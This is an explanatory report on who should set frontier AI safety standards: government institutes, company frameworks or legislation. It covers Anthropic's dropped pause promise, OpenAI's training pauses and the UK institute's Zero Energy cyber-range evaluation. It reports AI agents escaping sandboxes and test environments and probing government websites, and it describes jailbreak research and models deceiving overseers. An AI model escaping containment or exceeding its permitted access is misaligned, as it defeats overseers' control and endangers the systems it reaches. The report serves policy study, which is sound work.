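# Who should lead on frontier AI safety standards: government institutes, companies or legislation

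## What are the three routes to a frontier AI safety standard?

Frontier AI safety standards are requirements for how developers test, secure, contain and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. They can come from three places. Government institutes examine models by agreement with the companies that build them. The leading examples are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Companies make their own commitments, usually in a published safety framework that describes which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Legislatures pass laws with penalties, such as the European Union's AI Act. Governments disagree about which of these should lead, and several have changed course since 2025.

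### Which models, and which harms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the systems that developers build on them. Sixteen companies adopted nearly the same definition at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Their pledge, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Under that definition the frontier moves with every major release, so last year's leading model may no longer qualify. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines the term by danger, as highly capable foundation models (broadly trained models that developers can adapt to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" matters because many precautions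 have to start before anyone knows what a model can do.

An official can't tell from either definition which models a rule applies to. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that theirs was too imprecise for regulation, and suggested starting with models trained on very large amounts of computation, perhaps 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate that figure before training begins. But they also noted a drawback, that better data or algorithms can produce a leading model with less computation. In June 2026, the US government chose a test of ability. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, describes a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

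Most lists of the severe harms at issue begin with help for people who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and with advanced cyber-attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives these examples in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The other main worry is loss of control, in which a model deceives its overseers or acts outside the limits its developer intended. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought it unclear whether models would develop that way. By November 2026 British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee were describing AI agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

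A capability is dangerous in this sense only if it adds to what people can already do without the model. Anderljung and colleagues argued that if instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, evaluators should judge a model by how much easier it makes the weapon to build.

### What counts as a standard

A safety standard is a stated requirement for how a developer tests, secures, contains or releases a frontier model, specific enough that someone can check compliance. A promise to "deploy responsibly" is too vague to check. Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* points to comparable standards in other industries, such as limits on contaminants in food and required testing of aircraft.

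In a narrower sense, a "standard" is a formal document that experts write by consensus and that a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes. According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the existing ones on AI risk predate general-purpose models. That is one reason so much of the rule-making for frontier AI has happened outside these bodies.

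Standards also differ in what they pin down. Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help a novice make a pathogen.

A measurement standard specifies how to test a model, including which tasks the evaluators set, what the novice may use, and how hard the evaluators try to draw out the model's full ability. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that safety institutes make a standard if they agree that the best way to evaluate some topic is to take steps A to Z, and then build those steps into their domestic rules. The American cyber benchmark is another example, though an unusual one because the public cannot read it. According to the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the June order lets companies assess their models against this benchmark.

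A process standard sets what the developer must do and when. It might require the developer to run the pathogen test before release and report the result to the board. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed nine such processes in 2023. The accord that six companies signed with President Donald Trump in September 2026 is also a process standard. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee, as reported in Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

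A risk standard sets the level of risk that is unacceptable. In the pathogen case, it would state how much help a model must give a novice, even with safeguards in place, to rule out its release.

Risk standards are scarcer than other kinds. Most of the twelve company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contain thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes the point at which a model's abilities call for extra safeguards from the point at which, with safeguards in place, the developer may deploy it or train it further. Only the second kind of threshold settles what risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues compared five large developers' frameworks with formal risk standards and found that the frameworks often omitted the reasons for a threshold and the link between a test result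 and the severity or likelihood of harm.

Governments have not settled what level of AI risk is acceptable. In May 2024 twenty-seven nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two and a half years later the British MPs still put missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds at the top of their list of gaps. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) makes the same complaint in more technical terms, noting that aviation has a numerical target for catastrophic failure, 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion), while current AI standards are almost exclusively about process. It argues that neither engineers nor self-certifying companies can choose the equivalent number for AI, because the choice is a public one, and that no major jurisdiction has made it.

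### Four jobs, and who has the last word

For a standard to work, someone has to do each of four jobs: write the rule, get access to the model, check compliance, and act on a failure. Some of these can easily be done without the others. A good rule is little use to a tester who cannot access the model, and a tester who finds a failure may have no power to act on it. The MPs found ten gaps in Britain, including one for each job: no agreed risk thresholds, no statutory powers for model access, no independent verification of safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt deployment.

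The clearest way to tell the routes apart is to ask, for each job, whose decision stands when the parties disagree.

| Job | Institute-led | Company-led | Legislation-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Institute for its own tests; company for what it will release | Company | Legislature, or a regulator under its law |
| Gaining access | Company | Company | Regulator, by legal demand |
| Checking compliance | Institute for its own findings | Company, or an auditor it hires | Regulator, or a verifier it accredits |
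| Acting on a failure | Company | Company | Regulator and courts |

The institute route is closer to the company route than the names suggest. An institute decides how it tests and what it concludes, which adds a judgement that the company does not control. But the company decides whether to hand over the model and what to do about the findings. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that AISI "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when AISI and a company reach different conclusions.

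The legislation column describes a complete version of that route, and real laws may fill only part of it. A legislature can order developers to publish and follow a safety framework without specifying its thresholds, which leaves companies to write much of the rule. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Who does the checking can also vary. Three frontier AI bills were before the US Congress or in draft in early December 2026, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave testing to independent verifiers.

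Companies, officials and outside researchers take part in all three routes, so who takes part is a poor guide to which route a country is on. Trump signed the September 2026 accord, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, and he told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. A company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty under the accord, so the route is company-led. The Seoul pledge is similar, because home governments may advise on the thresholds for intolerable risk but the companies set them.

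Private organisations can also set standards under government authority. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives American precedents: the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board for financial audits, FINRA for securities, and NERC for the electricity grid. Institutes contribute to formal standards, and Fort (2024) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that they are well placed to do so because they combine in-house technical expertise with the standing of a government body. That may well be right, but supplying the text of a standard doesn't give an institute the power to enforce it.

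### Turning points, 2023 to 2026

- October 2023: President Joe Biden issued *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- November 2023: Four leading developers agreed at Britain's Bletchley summit to testing before release, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* recounts.
- May 2024: The first sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments.
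- January 2025: Trump revoked Biden's order, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).
- July 2025: The EU published its Code of Practice, a voluntary way for model providers to show that they meet the AI Act.
- September 2025: California enacted SB 53, the transparency law that Ziosi and co-authors (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, revisit a year on.
- December 2025: Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, as Ropes & Gray also record.
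- June 2026: Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for early government access to frontier models, and the White House stressed that it authorised no mandatory licensing.
- September 2026: Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI.
- December 2026: The accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

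### An early case for going beyond self-regulation

Anderljung and colleagues had already set out much of the argument over these routes in 2023. The 24 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities, think tanks and a law firm, though not all of them necessarily agreed with every claim. They called industry self-regulation "an important first step" but thought it unlikely to be enough.

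*Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* bases its case on three features of frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, sometimes after release, when users find new ways of prompting a model or connect it to other tools. Safeguards are hard to make reliable because people keep finding ways round them and the same ability often serves good and bad ends. Models also spread, and a developer cannot recall one once its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. The paper concludes that rules confined to sensitive uses, such as policing or critical infrastructure, would miss some of the worst risks, and that regulation has to reach the developer, starting before release.

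They proposed three building blocks:

1. Processes for setting standards, with experts, academics and consumer representatives involved alongside developers.
2. Visibility for regulators, through registration, reporting requirements and protection for whistleblowers.
3. Mechanisms to ensure compliance, which cover both the checking and the acting.

The compliance block has three levels of increasing strictness. The first is voluntary certification. The second is a supervisory authority that can name offenders, fine them and, in the worst cases, shut them out of the market. The third is a licence to deploy a model widely, and possibly one to develop it, since a model can be stolen or used internally before release. The paper reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities and suggests that it could be excessive for the systems of 2023.

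They also outlined what the standards should contain: risk assessment, scrutiny by outside experts, deployment rules based on the assessed risk, and continued monitoring, with a lighter reassessment perhaps every three months. A developer that could not control a severe risk should not deploy the model and should consider deleting it. A year later, companies adopted a softer version of this last rule in the Seoul commitments, promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

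The paper is weaker on why self-regulation would fall short. There was little record of company commitments to examine in 2023, so it relies on comparisons with aviation, medicines, banking and power generation, where governments already license what firms do. It acknowledges that early rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology, burden safety research and entrench the largest firms, and that a regulator without enough expertise could be captured by the companies it oversees. It makes licensing conditional on evidence of large-scale risk that other approaches could not handle, but does not say how much evidence would be enough. The signatories of the 2026 accord accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn their measures into law, but Mascellino reports no date for doing so.

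## How well do companies' voluntary commitments work?

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues had few company promises to judge. Leading developers have since signed two large sets of commitments, written safety frameworks and revised them repeatedly. OpenAI has also halted its own training. Companies have mostly kept the promises that required little sacrifice, but they have a worse record on those that might make them stop while a rival continues.

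### What the companies promised

In July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments cover safety, security and public trust (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). On safety, companies promised to have both staff and outsiders red-team their models (attack them to find flaws), and to share information about dangers with governments and each other. On security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The other four promises were to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what models can and can't do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

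The July wording of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. In September the White House widened it to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The companies meant to keep to the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, but the White House created no mechanism for monitoring compliance.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding, because each company had to decide in advance what level of risk would make it stop. The sixteen signatories included Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. According to the text archived by AGORA, each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. In it, the company had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it chose them, and describe what it would do if a model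 reached one. Companies also promised to assign staff and resources to this work, and to share details too sensitive to publish with their home governments.

The Seoul text also lets signatories change their approach to any of its eight paragraphs if they publish their reasons. This includes the paragraph in which they promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't contain, so a company can drop that promise and still comply with the pledge.

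The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, supports companies' voluntary safety work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It lets members exchange information about risks and publishes technical reports on how to implement safety frameworks. Brundage suggests that such a body could keep standards closely tied to daily practice, though he would prefer Congress to back those standards with fines.

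### One framework, from threshold to safeguard

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and reached version 3.3 in May 2026. The policy covers several dangers, and biological weapons are the clearest example of how it works.

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards are mainly for models that reach a capability threshold: they could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. A separate threshold covers novel weapons, and Anthropic revised it in May 2026 to match the danger more closely.

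Anthropic's quick tests mostly measure biological knowledge, and its models now pass most of them. Although a failure would be reassuring, a pass doesn't prove that a model could help someone make a weapon in practice. Anthropic therefore supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic applies the safeguards anyway in this "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026).

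Anthropic's 2024 plan for ASL-3 had four layers of protection against misuse:

- Controls on who can use the model, with looser settings for vetted partners.
- Classifiers, which are AI models that screen users' requests and the model's answers as it writes them.
- Slower monitoring afterwards, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model.
- A rapid-response procedure for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

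The same plan included security measures to stop anyone stealing the weights, such as requiring several people to approve access. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Since February 2026 it has also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months that considers capabilities, threats and safeguards together.

Anthropic sets its own thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. Versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy up to 2.2 provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, but neither power lets it block a release. Google DeepMind also handles oversight internally, through an AGI Safety Council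 that reviews how the company carries out its framework, as Ayobami (2025) notes in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

### Why let companies lead?

Companies know more about their models than anyone else does, as even people who want binding rules concede. Ayobami argues for a regulator with the power to license models, but accepts that the labs are currently better placed than regulators to evaluate capabilities and safeguards. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly wants government to have the final authority, with the labs' expertise informing the rules.

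Companies also have access to their models at every stage. They can examine a model while it is still in training and watch how it behaves when staff use it. An outside tester who receives a finished model a few weeks before release will miss some of what the developer can see. The incident behind OpenAI's September 2026 pause, for example, happened during a training run.

Companies can also update voluntary commitments quickly. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it three times by the end of May, while ISO's review cycle is five years. On September 28, 2026, eight days after that training incident, OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any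 frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

Companies can loosen a voluntary standard as quickly as they can tighten it. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that standard's security requirements. The earlier version didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have been, but nobody outside the company had to agree.

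Voluntary commitments can also serve as prototypes for laws, which is why several people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* valued them. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer, and this partly happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first Responsible Scaling Policy, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since made publishing such frameworks compulsory. This is good evidence that companies can invent workable standards, but it doesn't show whether they keep to them.

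### The White House promises, scored

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to measure how well companies kept their voluntary commitments. They broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the full team settled the rest.

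The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed last, scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum's members are mostly the richest developers, and all six were among the first seven companies to sign, so the gap doesn't show that the Forum made them safer.

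Results varied even more between promises. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, with eleven scoring zero, and 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but doing so also promotes its products. The 92% average for marking AI-generated content overstates their performance, since companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that made them averaged 84%.

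These scores measure what outsiders could confirm, which may be more or less than what companies did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish, and a company might guard its model weights well but have good reasons not to disclose how. Elsewhere the scoring was lenient. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what any company did. Still, a public pledge gives people little to rely on when outsiders can't confirm nearly half of it.

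### The Seoul promises

The Seoul commitments have had no comparable audit. METR compared twelve company policies, but sixteen companies originally signed the commitments, so some signatories had probably not published a framework. METR wasn't scoring compliance, though, and some companies may have published a framework later.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and limits, even though it had promised at the Seoul summit to report both publicly. Earlier, four developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit to let AISI test their models before release, but three had yet to give it access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

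Existing frameworks are hard to compare. Ayobami notes that Meta's applied the strictest safeguards only if a model had every capability needed for a given attack, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act if it had only some of them. The same model could therefore meet one company's threshold but not another's, even if both companies honoured their commitments.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. xAI and Mistral had signed the commitments at Seoul, so signing did not guarantee good practice. However, the index grades safety in general, and its publisher campaigns for stricter control of AI. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the method penalises developers that release their weights, since their customers can build in their own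 safety controls. That is a fair point about controls on use, but it doesn't explain how a developer would contain a dangerous model after publishing the weights.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of its safety policy, released on February 24, 2026, removed that promise. The new version lists what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do, and separately lists more ambitious measures that it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. A revision in April clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

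Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests no longer produced clear answers, so it couldn't persuade others to act on a threshold. Second, governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. It cited a RAND report, which found that the security needed to keep out the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the higher safety levels so they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

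An executive gave a blunter reason in a TIME interview quoted by Semafor, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such pledges worthless.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the policy also led Anthropic to build the ASL-3 safeguards. But the commitment to pause was the part of the policy that mattered most if safety work fell behind. Anthropic removed it before reaching the higher safety levels, where it was most likely to constrain the company.

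On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) while racing to build it first, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible.

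The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is accurate, but "quietly" is unfair because the company published a long explanation on the day of the change. The statement mainly concerns Anthropic's reputation. It acknowledges that rivals are in the same race and offers no argument that they are safer. Wang and colleagues had ranked Anthropic second of sixteen, using evidence from before the change.

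Anthropic did not answer the statement directly. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had sought a race to the top on safety and remained true to its vision. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that in September, after a departing researcher accused the company of gambling with people's lives, it had claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Neither reply addresses its former promise to pause.

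### OpenAI stops itself

The best evidence that voluntary commitments can work is OpenAI's pause from September 20 to October 1, 2026. An AI agent in a training run had got past restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further red-teaming.

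No law or regulator required OpenAI's latest pause in training. It was the company's second in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The two pauses show that a leading developer can stop training quickly, and more than once, while competing with other developers.

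*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November account of its controls, covers containment during research, monitoring of models in internal use and safeguards after release. But the company chose when to stop, what to fix and when it had fixed enough. The September pause also lasted only eleven days and followed an embarrassing failure. Hours before announcing the wider halt, OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. It would be harder for a company to take a long pause because of a test result, before anything has gone wrong, and the September episode doesn't show that OpenAI would do so.

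### Why two labs might both skip a test

Companies often blame competition for their weaker promises. A simple game shows the logic: two labs each decide whether to run a slow, expensive safety test before releasing a model. The numbers below are invented and show what each outcome is worth to each lab.

| | Lab B tests | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 2, B gets 14 |
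| Lab A skips | A gets 14, B gets 2 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If Lab B tests, Lab A gets 10 by testing and 14 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 2 by testing and 5 by skipping. A therefore does better by skipping whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both skip and get 5 each, although each would have got 10 if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test doesn't help, because it doesn't change any number in the table.

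A penalty for skipping tests does change the payoffs. If the expected penalty is above 4, a lab that skips while the other tests gets less than 14 − 4 = 10, against 10 for testing. A lab that skips while the other also skips gets less than 5 − 4 = 1, against 2 for testing. Each lab therefore tests regardless of what the other does. If the penalty is between 3 and 4, one lab tests and the other skips, because skipping is better only when the other lab tests.

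The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. For the expected penalty to exceed 4, the fine must exceed 8 if a regulator catches half of violations, or 40 if it catches one in ten. Better detection can therefore substitute for a much larger fine.

Labs can sometimes escape the dilemma without a regulator, because they release many models and face the same choice each time. Suppose each lab tests until the other skips, then never tests again. A lab that skips gains an extra 4 in that round but gets 5 instead of 10 in every later round. Testing is the better choice if the lab values each round at least 4/9 as much as the one before. But this works only if each lab can see whether the other tested and believes that later rounds will matter. A lab that expects the first self-improving AI to settle the race for good has little reason to care about later rounds.

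### Do real labs behave this way?

Voluntary commitments work in some respects, but competition can weaken them. Anthropic's earlier policy let the company lower its safeguards if another lab reached or neared a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards of its own. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned in September 2026, said each company cared more about beating its rivals than about safety. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a spiral in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

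The heads of the labs also talk as if they would prefer a joint slowdown but can't bring one about alone. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators stepping in. In September 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, although Siddiqui thought agreement might be difficult (*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). Later that month Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

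Other evidence does not fit well with the idea that companies always benefit from skipping their commitments. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 on its own, and OpenAI stopped training twice. The companies in the closest competition also took the top places in the White House study, when they would have had the worst records if that idea were right.

The most likely explanation is that the payoffs differ from one precaution to another. Anthropic found that ASL-3 placed a reasonable burden on its operations, so it had little to gain by skipping it. A lab that skips a precaution also bears some of the harm itself. If an escaped agent would harm OpenAI more than carrying on would benefit it, stopping is in OpenAI's own interest, even without a regulator. The game describes a long pause much better, because the loss from falling behind is large and certain, while much of the harm from a disaster would fall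 on people outside the company.

Real penalties can take forms other than fines. Brundage lists insurance premiums, purchasing rules and investors' checks among the ways to reward companies that meet a standard. All of these depend on knowing whether a company has met it. He also warns that suspicion between competitors is already driving them to cut corners, as expected in the repeated game when neither lab can see what the other has done. Most of the evidence about whether companies meet a standard currently belongs to the companies themselves, and outsiders need their permission to check it.

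## What can a safety institute achieve without legal powers?

Governments set up safety institutes partly so that some of the evidence on model safety would come from outside the companies. An institute employs its own researchers, tests models that developers give it access to, and reports its findings to the developer and its own government. Britain's AISI has worked this way since November 2023, and the American centre, CAISI, since 2024. Nearly everything they have learned has depended on companies agreeing to take part.

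### Who does the testing

AISI is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The taskforce it grew out of received an initial £100 million in 2023. By February 2024 AISI had hired 23 researchers, and by May its technical team had more than 30 members, according to its progress reports. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with drawing top technical people into government even though private companies pay more.

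CAISI belongs to NIST, the standards agency within the US Department of Commerce, and has always been smaller. Congress allotted at most $10 million in 2024 to set up its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still described it as "tiny". By then the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

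### What the companies agree to

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to sign agreements with the American institute, in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026.

AISI collaborates voluntarily with OpenAI and Anthropic. It expanded its work with Google DeepMind through a research memorandum in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities and safeguards. In April 2024, the UK and US institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. By the end of that year, they had published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

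AISI concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best general-purpose systems. It had evaluated more than 30 by December 2025, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the British trade body techUK.

Some of AISI's tests measure what a model can do in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology. Evaluators may switch off its safeguards for these tests, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Other tests leave the safeguards on and measure how hard they are to defeat. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems. AISI also tests whether models act against their users' intentions, as it did in 2025 with a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

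The public sees only part of the results. AISI has published some evaluations of individual models, but its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, combined results from many models to show overall trends. Combining results protects companies' confidential information, but it also prevents readers from working out which developer did worst.

If AISI disagrees with a developer about a release, it can argue with the company, warn ministers or publish its findings, but it can't overrule the company. No post listed on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 announces such a dispute. These disputes may be rare, or they may stay private.

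### The Zero Energy evaluation

AISI's most striking results so far come from a test of models' hacking ability that it published on December 1, 2026. In the test, a model must break into a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, without human help. It has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in order and recover when one fails.

This range, which AISI named Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Designers of AISI's earlier ranges had deliberately left a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy had no such route, so a model had to discover a weakness that the designers didn't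 know about.

AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, a figure that made headlines but was far from typical. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a perfect score is still informative. If the runs were independent, a model with a success rate below about 78% would have had at most about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

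AISI was also struck by how the two Astra models succeeded. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, which imitated a small, weakly defended network and did contain a planted route. AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer.

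Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways in which the conditions favoured the models. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so although they had no login details, they in effect began as an attacker with a foothold in the network. In its next version, AISI plans to separate attacks that start outside the network from those that start inside. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in.

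The models were also at a disadvantage because they had no internet access. AISI considers the results a minimum, since a single test may not reveal everything a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so the results can't show whether OpenAI is ahead of its rivals.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with them. The evaluation therefore shows that GPT-6.2 Astra is dangerous without safeguards, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough, and both questions matter for a release.

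The institute can test a model while the company is still preparing its release. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. On November 17 OpenAI published the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users. AISI's results became public two weeks later.

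AISI's findings supported OpenAI's rating. A company's judgement of its own model is more credible when a government team with no product to sell agrees with it. But this was an easy case for a voluntary system, because AISI and OpenAI agreed about the danger. It doesn't show what would happen if they disagreed.

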